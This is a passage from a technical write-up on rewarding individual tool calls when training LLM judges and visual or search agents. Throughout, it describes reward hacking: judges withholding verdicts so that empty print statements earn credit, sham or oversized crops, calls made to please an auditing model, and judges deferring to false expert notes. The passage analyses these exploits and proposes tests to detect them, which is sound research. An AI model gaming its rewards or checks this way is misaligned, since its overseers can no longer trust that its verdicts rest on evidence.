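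Each question comes with a list of the facts needed to answer it. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent must identify the king, then his father, then the father's dynasty. Suppose a search finds the king and the dynasty but not the father. Counting the facts found gives the search two thirds of the credit. A stricter rule gives it one third, because the dynasty counts only once the agent has found the father. Under both rules, a search earns credit only for exceeding the best total so far, so finding the same passage again earns nothing.

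Huang and colleagues then assigned this credit in two ways. The first adds it to the reward for the whole rollout. The second compares searches at the same step across rollouts and gives the credit to the query's tokens. Outcome-only training had an average answer score of 51.3 over the questions in seven benchmarks.

| What earns credit | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the query |
|---|---|---|
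| Any needed fact | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| A fact whose prerequisites are known | 52.8 | 53.0 |

The simple count was the better signal when credit went to the query, but not when it went to the whole rollout. To test whether credit had to reach the right search, the researchers shuffled it among rollouts at the same step. Shuffling lowered the score from 54.3 to 52.2 with the simple count, and from 53.5 to 50.4 with a cruder signal that checks only whether the retrieved text contains the answer. The 50.4 was below the score from outcome-only training.

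The agent trained with query credit searched better than the outcome-only agent but was no better at using the results. On 1,200 separate questions, it found 32.0% of the needed evidence on average, against 27.5% for the outcome-only agent, in about the same number of searches. When the two agents found the same share of the evidence, they answered about equally well. A judge trained this way might learn to write a good word counter but still ignore the count when judging.

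Comparing calls step by step also weakens the guarantee that repeated calls earn nothing. Suppose the third calls in four rollouts change the chance of a right verdict by 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If the zero comes from a repeated call, that call gets an advantage of +1.41 because it is above the group's mean. Huang and colleagues avoid this because their credits are never negative, so a repeat with zero credit can never be above the mean.

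Even when a reward can credit individual calls, most calls may get no credit. In *AdaVDR* (2026), a paper on agents that research questions about videos, the share of calls without credit fell only from 78.8% to 68.3% during training.

### Checks that confirm a verdict

Before-and-after credit is least reliable for a check that usually confirms the judge's existing verdict. Suppose a judge has 90% confidence in its verdict, is right 90% of the time, and can run a check that always shows the correct verdict. The check raises accuracy from 0.90 to 1, so its value is 0.10. If a check gets a credit of 1 for correcting the verdict and 0 for leaving it unchanged, this one gets 0 nine times in ten and 1 once.

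The average credit is exactly 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0.30, so the judge would need about 36 such checks before the average was twice its standard error. If eight rollouts err independently, all eight start with the right opinion 43% of the time, and no check in those groups receives any credit. A small penalty for calls makes this worse, because GRPO magnifies the penalty in such groups. A short training run could easily teach the judge to skip a check whose average benefit is much larger than the penalty.

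TACO treats these confirmations as redundant, and deleting the output in Search-G1 would leave the verdict unchanged. Crediting the change in the judge's confidence would give a steadier signal. A judge that chooses between A and B assigns a probability to each, and reading off the one for the reference label takes little computation. In the example this probability starts at 0.9 when the judge's opinion is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, and the check raises it to 1:

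| Credit for | Opinion was right | Opinion was wrong | Average | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of verdict | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | About 36 |
| Change in probability | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | About 7 |
| Change in log-probability | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | About 16 |

The last column gives the number of checks after which the average is twice its standard error. Credit for confidence rewards every confirming check, but it no longer equals the gain in accuracy. The change in probability averages 0.18 for a check that raises accuracy by 0.10, so a judge trained on it would also make some checks whose gain is too small to justify them.

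In information theory terms, the log-probability version's average of 0.33 is the amount of uncertainty that the check removes. *InfoPO* (2026), which studies agents that interact with users, proves a related result, that the average of its own credit equals the mutual information between the feedback and the agent's next action.

A confirming call may also be useful in ways that accuracy and confidence don't measure. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists inspectable evidence, such as a log entry or a table row that the judge can cite, among the things tools provide. Someone auditing the verdict might want that evidence even when the judge was already certain.

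### How the credit can go wrong

A judge can inflate a call's credit by withholding its preference until after the call. Suppose it has a 0.90 chance of picking the better response from reading alone. If it states its preference before running an empty print statement, the call gets 0 credit. If it keeps its reasoning evenly balanced until after the print, its chance of being right appears to rise from 0.50 to 0.90, and the call gets 0.40.

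Feng and colleagues prove that TACO resists a related trick, in which the agent writes its answer early and raises both scores equally. The proof does not cover an agent that lowers only the first score. TACO's scoring allows this, because an unreadable first answer scores 0 and a right answer afterward produces a difference of +1.

One remedy is to take the first reading from the prompt alone, before the judge writes anything, and to credit the early reasoning as well as the calls. If that reading is 0.60, an honest judge earns +0.30 for its reasoning and 0 for the print, while a judge that withholds its opinion earns −0.10 for its reasoning and +0.40 for the print. Both total +0.30, so withholding gains nothing when the total is applied to the whole rollout. But if training credits each part separately, it still reinforces the empty print.

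A subtler error is that TACO's difference includes the judge's reasoning after the output, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, so an empty print gets credit if the judge happens to think of a better argument afterward. *IG-Search* (2026) suggests a way to isolate the output's effect. It credits a search by comparing the probability of the reference answer given the retrieved documents with its probability given random ones. A developer could likewise replace a program's output with an unrelated program's and compare the results, in which case an empty print should get almost no credit.

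Misleading outputs can earn credit too. If a faulty program counts 35 words in a 321-word response and the limit is 350, the judge still reaches the right verdict, and the program earns as much credit as a correct one. Conversely, a sensible search that returns an outdated page can change a right verdict to a wrong one and be penalized. Such accidents matter less over many rollouts, as long as good calls help more often than they mislead.

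Wrong preference labels are harder to average away. If a share e of the labels in a two-way choice is wrong at random, the measured gain from a call is

(1 − 2e)(p1 − p0)

With 10% of labels wrong, the gain from the word count shrinks from 0.38 to 0.30, which is still a clear signal. But labeling errors may cluster where tools matter most. For example, people comparing two essays may prefer the livelier one without noticing that it misses the word limit. If more than half the labels on such prompts are wrong, the gain turns negative, and training penalizes the word count even though it correctly showed which essay missed the limit.

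Asking a second model to score calls avoids some of these problems, but the agent can learn to exploit that model. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work could mislead the scoring model by rerunning the same test several times. It uses fixed rules to detect repeated or empty commands. These rules can only subtract reward, so the agent cannot earn anything by satisfying them. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which studies agents that work with images, uses a frozen model to decide whether each call meets one of the task's goals. Only the first call to meet a goal earns credit for it.

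The second model also makes ordinary mistakes. Human reviewers found that 89% of the necessity labels used by Ma and colleagues were correct, as were 89% of the quality labels. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a language model decided whether search results supported an agent's claims and was right 91% of the time, though the test covered only 67 claims from ten rollouts. Using such a model to train a judge assumes that the model can already recognize a useful check, which is part of what the judge is supposed to learn.

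### Has anyone trained a judge this way?

No published work appears to train a response judge by rewarding each tool call according to how the verdict changed after it. Xu and colleagues give TIR-Judge one reward per rollout, and *OpenReward* rewards the choice of search engine rather than the effect of the search.

Two methods for training fact-checking agents come closer to crediting each call for what it changed. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) rewards an agent for its questions and searches as well as its verdict, but then compares total rewards for whole rollouts. *ToE* (2026) rewards a search agent after every step, with a weight of 0.5 on the change in the claim's estimated veracity and a penalty of 0.01 per step. This resembles before-and-after credit with a small penalty for calls, but the agent gathers evidence about a claim rather than comparing responses.

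*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) takes a different approach to training ARBITER, a judge that decides whether a program solves a coding problem. In a trial where the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge's tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to less than one, and its accuracy on held-out problems stayed between 56% and 58%. About 85% of the programs in the training data were faulty, so the judge could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them.

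The final reward gives little for correctly rejecting a program unless the judge also supplies a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Because the reward depends on this evidence and not on whether the judge changed its judgment, the judge gains nothing by hiding its initial judgment, and a test that confirms that judgment earns as much as one that overturns it. The method requires proof that a computer can check. A failed test input can prove that a program is faulty, and a word count could prove that a response breaks a length limit, but no equivalent proof exists for a weak argument or a clumsy chat reply.

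## How judges earn credit with superficial calls, and how to detect them

A counterexample that a computer can check is hard to fake. Most rewards for tool use are easier to satisfy, because they depend on whether a call ran, which tool it used or how many calls there were. Each of these rules leaves room for a different superficial call:

| What the reward asks for | A superficial call that satisfies it | Evidence so far |
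|---|---|---|
| Code that runs without errors | A program that only prints "checked" | No reports of it in judges |
| The approved search engine | A query to that engine whose results go unread | One judge searched too much, but nobody measured whether it used the results |
| A minimum number of calls | Filler searches or trivial programs | Possible in search agents, but nobody has measured it |
| At least one call | One sham check on every prompt | Strong signs of it in agents that work with images; no direct test on judges |

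Some of these rules, such as TIR-Judge's error rule, only allow superficial calls, while others, such as a minimum number of calls or a usage bonus, reward them. Even when such calls are rewarded, a judge that has learned from sensible programs may rarely try an empty print, so training has few examples to reinforce.

### What is known about judges

There is little evidence about superficial calls by trained judges. The judge in *OpenReward* searched too much when its bonus did not depend on correctness. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning behavior that raises the reward without serving its purpose. But a high search rate does not show that the judge ignored what it found. For TIR-Judge, Xu and colleagues counted code errors and trained a comparison judge without code execution. Neither result shows whether a given verdict depended on a given output, because a program can run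 without errors and still check nothing, and the comparison is between two separately trained models.

The most direct test on a reward model is still the one in which a weather report was altered, and Themis's scores mostly followed the altered report. But Themis's training included no reward for tool use that it could exploit.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies a system as an agentic judge only if the findings from its checks inform a later assessment or the verdict. A reward that only counts calls gives the same credit when the judge ignores those findings.

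Even a judge that makes real checks may not act on what it finds. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four language models tools for inspecting other agents' work, such as edited files or a changed database. Each model judged whether an agent had completed its task, first normally and then with a false note added, which said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They reversed about one in ten even when the note's writer admitted to only skimming the work.

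In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, both with and without the note in its prompt. With the note, it marked the migration as failed anyway. Brown and colleagues had another language model compare each pair of runs to find what changed. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise checked the work, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In the rest, the judge invented support for the note or stopped checking at the first sign that the note was right.

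The Claude judges' correct verdicts were also more likely to flip in runs with more turns (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while two open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern. The Claude result does not prove that checking made those judges easier to mislead, because harder tasks may both take more turns and leave more room for doubt. But the findings suggest that the number of calls is a poor measure of how firmly a verdict is based on evidence.

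*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a similar gap in judges without tools. The judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and they could answer that the evidence was mixed. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, their lists usually included items on both sides. This was less common for two open-weight judges, whose lists included both sides in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

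None of these experiments trained a judge with a tool reward, but they show that a judge can collect evidence and then disregard it. A judge that did this would still receive the full bonus for successful calls.

### Calls that miss the point

Agents that answer questions about images provide much more evidence, because it is fairly easy to see whether a crop shows the relevant part of the image. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about half of correct answers came with at least one crop of the right region. In the other half, the agent must have answered from the full image or guessed.

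Their own method has the agent audit its calls. After each call that produces an image, a second copy of the same model sees only the question and the new image, and decides whether the image helps. The agent receives this decision and a short reason. If the image does not help, the agent never sees it. The decision also sets the tool reward:

tool reward = 0.2 × (share of calls that ran and produced a helpful image)

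A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, while bad formatting and an answer that does not follow from the reasoning each subtract 0.2. Because the tool reward depends on the share of crops that help, a second helpful crop adds nothing and a useless one lowers the reward. This discourages useless crops, but it also penalizes sensible retries, since an agent that misses on its first crop and succeeds on its second earns a tool reward of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

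To measure the effect, the researchers looked at correct answers that came with crops and had a much larger model decide whether any crop was relevant. They kept the images that the agent's own audit would have removed. The accuracy column gives averages over three sets of questions about visual details and three about visual reasoning, and the last three columns give the share of answers with a relevant crop, all in percent:

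| Training | Accuracy, details / reasoning | V* Bench | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4 / 51.3 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| Audit does not inform the agent | 77.8 / 49.5 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Audit does not affect the reward | 78.1 / 50.2 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Neither | 76.1 / 48.4 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |

On HRBench-8K, the share of correct answers that came with a relevant crop rose from 4.6% to 53.1%, while accuracy on questions about details rose by only 3.3 points on average. The agent evidently did not need a relevant crop for most of its correct answers.

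The audit reward worked only at modest weights. Wang, Xing and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.2, relevance stopped improving and accuracy fell, most sharply on reasoning questions. They think a large weight leads the agent to favor "judge-pleasing calls" (the judge is the auditing model) over correct answers. The agent still made about one call per question at every weight, so counting calls would not have revealed the problem.

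The auditing model learned partly from questionable labels. In the examples it imitated, the researchers assumed that the only call in a one-call solution was helpful, and that in a two-call solution the first was unhelpful and the second helpful. A larger model then wrote reasons to match these labels. If the first crop did show the target, the researchers instructed that model to blame imprecise cropping. A different, stronger model still rated the final agent's crops as more relevant, so the method did more than teach the agent to satisfy a lax auditor.

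All of this measures only whether a tool call is relevant. An agent can crop the right region and still take its answer from the full image, without relying on the crop.

### Crops that could be noise

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping*, tested reliance directly. They noticed that DeepEyes, an agent whose training gave a bonus for correct answers that used a tool, often stated its answer before cropping and then used the crop to confirm it. To find out whether the crops mattered, they replaced them with random noise or with a perfect crop of the relevant region. They ran the same test on CoF, an agent that had learned from examples. "High" and "low" describe how much detail the agent saw in the full image, while the crops always came from the original. The figures are accuracy in percent:

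| Agent and detail | Benchmark | Own crop | Noise | Perfect crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, high | HRBench-8K | 68.0 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| DeepEyes, high | V* Bench | 85.9 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| CoF, high | HRBench-8K | 70.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| CoF, high | V* Bench | 88.5 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| DeepEyes, low | HRBench-8K | 63.5 | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| DeepEyes, low | V* Bench | 75.9 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| CoF, low | HRBench-8K | 60.5 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
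| CoF, low | V* Bench | 72.8 | 68.1 | 83.8 |

When the full image was detailed, replacing DeepEyes's crops with noise changed its accuracy by about one question on each benchmark. The same replacement cost CoF 6.3 points on V* Bench, so CoF used some of its crops. Both agents relied on crops somewhat more when the full image was blurry, but DeepEyes still lost only 1.1 points on V* Bench.

Zhao and colleagues blame the training data. The agents had trained with crops from an image they could already see at the same resolution, so a crop contained nothing new. To fix this, the researchers shrank each training image until the model's answer differed from its answer at full resolution, and took the crops from the original so that they would add detail. The reward still included a bonus for correct answers that used a tool, much like the bonus in DeepEyes.

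After this training, the agent was 18.5 points more accurate with a perfect crop than with noise on HRBench-8K, 10.5 points on HRBench-4K and 11.0 on V* Bench. For an agent trained the earlier way, the differences were 4.5, 0.5 and 3.2. Accuracy with the agent's own crops also rose, from 61.0% to 69.9% on HRBench-8K. A usage bonus can therefore produce real checks if the prompts cannot be solved without them.

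The change created a new shortcut. A larger crop contains more of the missing detail, so the agent began making its crops too large. On V* Bench questions about an object's attributes, the overlap between its crops and the correct region fell from 39.1% to 25.7%. A second round of training, on 256 images with hand-drawn boxes, rewarded tighter crops and raised the overlap to 37.4%.

A developer could similarly withhold information from a judge, for instance by showing it a shortened copy of a long report and letting it open the full passages. But the judge might then learn to open passages out of habit, which would be unnecessary once it could see the whole report.

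Judges may also have less opportunity than these agents to ignore their tools. A word count is hard to get just by reading, and a search can return facts that are not in the prompt. The search agents that Cheng and colleagues tested rarely kept an answer once its supporting fact had changed, so findings about crops may not apply to searches.

### Calls that return nothing

In tests like the noise test, an agent that has always received an image after a call may do worse without one simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* by removing the images from training too. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One version received the images its calls produced, and the other always received a line of text saying that the image had been skipped.

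Over six benchmarks, the version without images averaged 71.2% and the version with them 69.8%, so the images did not help. The tools as a whole did not help either. Before training, the same model averaged 73.9% when it answered directly and 60.8% when it had to use the tool format. Training mainly recovered the accuracy lost to the format, so these results provide little evidence about what images contribute when a tool improves accuracy.

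Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a call is its text, which specifies where to look and what to look for. They tested this by removing parts of the text from 9,500 training examples. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy was 73.1% with the full text, 66.3% without the code and 61.8% without the reasoning. With both removed, it was 71.6%. They attribute the 71.6% to the model falling back on answering directly. This is plausible, but the ability to answer directly could also account for most of the 73.1%. In another experiment, shuffling the crop coordinates among training examples changed average accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so the agent can't have needed correct coordinates.

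The reinforcement learning results cast more doubt on call counts. The reward was 80% accuracy and 20% format, with no bonus for tool calls. The version that received images had stopped calling tools by step 300. The version that received only the placeholder still called them on 75% of questions at step 800, although the calls had never shown it anything. Each version was trained only once, so the contrast may not be reliable, but the placeholder run shows that calls can persist even when they provide no information and no rule rewards them.

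### Testing whether a verdict depends on a call

These experiments suggest three tests for a judge. A developer can delete a call's output, replace it with a false one, or disable the tool, and then compare the new verdicts with the originals. After a deletion or replacement, the judge has to redo everything that followed the output, because its old reasoning may still contain the result, such as a sentence giving the word count.

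The next table returns to the check that always shows the correct verdict, run by a judge that is already right 90% of the time. It compares a judge that follows the output with one that ignores it:

| Test | Follows output: verdicts changed | Follows output: accuracy | Ignores output: verdicts changed | Ignores output: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal output | – | 100% | – | 90% |
| Output deleted | 10% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
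| Output replaced with its opposite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Tool disabled | 10% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Replacing the tool's output distinguishes the two judges immediately, but deleting it barely does, because the check usually confirms the verdict the judge would have reached without it. Even for the judge that follows the output, there is a 12% chance that deleting it changes no verdicts in a sample of 20.

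*ProofPatch* (2026) gives an example of a check that rightly changes few verdicts. A language model judged whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, matched their informal originals. Adding evidence from Lean's checker to the prompt barely changed the judge's accuracy, which was 84.0% with the evidence and 84.5% without it. The checker had found 47 statements to be false or contradictory, and the judge had already rejected 40 of them. When the researchers let the evidence overrule the judge, the other seven verdicts changed, five of them for the better. A test based on overall accuracy would have missed this benefit.

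Verdicts also change by chance. A judge that picks A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time will give different verdicts in 18% of pairs of runs on the same input. Taking the majority of three runs, as Brown and colleagues did, would reduce this to about 5%. A developer should also rerun the judge with the original output to learn how many changes to expect by chance.

When a test replaces a tool's output with a false one, the false output must be believable, because a judge is right to reject a count of 35 words for a full-page essay. It must also change the correct verdict. If a response has 321 words and the limit is 350, changing the count to 334 should not affect the verdict, but changing it to 372 should. Testing both counts helps distinguish a judge that uses the count, which will change its verdict only at 372, from one that reacts to any edited output, which may change its verdict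 at both.

A judge that passes the replacement test may accept whatever it reads, an outdated web page as readily as a correct count. The false expert notes show how much harm this can do.

Disabling the tool measures how much having it helps. But a drop in accuracy like ARM-Thinker's can come from lost evidence or from the judge not being used to working without the tool. Writing a program may also help a judge organize its reasoning, whatever the program returns. Training a second judge without the tool, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids testing a judge in an unfamiliar situation but requires another full training run.

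Average accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts, so a developer needs to compare verdicts one by one. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with shuffled coordinates, the two models had nearly the same accuracy but gave different answers to 12.4% of questions. If a tool corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same even though 20 verdicts depended on the tool.

### How well the defences work

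No single defence stops every kind of superficial call:

| Superficial call | Correctness condition | Cap on calls | Payment for a better verdict | Auditing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that only prints text | Pays if the verdict is right | Allows it | Pays nothing on average | Can reject it from the code |
| Query whose results go unread | Pays if the verdict is right | Allows it | Pays nothing on average | May accept it if the results look relevant |
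| Filler to reach a minimum | Pays if the verdict is right | Limits the number | Pays nothing, but the minimum still does | Catches repeats more easily than new, irrelevant queries |
| One sham check per prompt | Pays if the verdict is right | Allows it | Pays nothing on average | May accept it if it looks relevant |

When the bonus for calling a tool depends on a correct verdict, a judge can still earn it by running an empty print statement and guessing right. This correctness condition can also discourage tool use. When Wang, Xing and colleagues gave their audit reward only for correct answers, the share of calls that failed to run spiked to about 18%, and the agent then stopped calling tools. They explain that the agent got no reward for writing working code on questions it could not answer. In *OpenReward*, however, removing the condition caused too many searches, so its effect seems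 to depend on the rest of the reward and on how well the model already uses its tools.

A cap on tool calls limits the number of filler calls but not their share of the total. With a cap of three, a judge can still use all three on empty print statements. Adding a minimum makes this worse, because each filler call then uses up room for a real check.

Rewarding improvement addresses the problem most directly, but the reward has to go to the call that caused the improvement. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) trains a visual agent with a score for how much tools help on each question, rewarding tool use where they help and penalizing it where they don't. This should reduce needless calls. However, the score is set per question, so an empty print on a word-count prompt could earn as much as a real count. Comparing the verdict just before and after each call would distinguish them, unless the judge waits until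 after the print to state a verdict it had already reached.

An auditing model can catch an empty print by reading the code, though a fixed rule could do that with less compute. It is harder to recognize a plausible search whose result the judge ignores. The audit in *FaithEyes* cannot do this, because it sees the image but not how the agent used it. Showing the auditor the judge's reasoning would help, but that reasoning could also contain arguments for the judge's own calls. Brown and colleagues found that a note asserting a fault swayed a judge far more than a note asking it to check for one. An auditor might likewise give too much weight to a confident claim that a search had answered the question.

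The deletion and replacement tests are harder to exploit if the developer leaves them out of the reward. If training rewarded a judge for changing its verdict whenever a tool's output changed, the judge could earn that reward by following every output, true or false. The developer can instead run the tests on separate prompts and use the results to choose between rewards or decide when to stop training.
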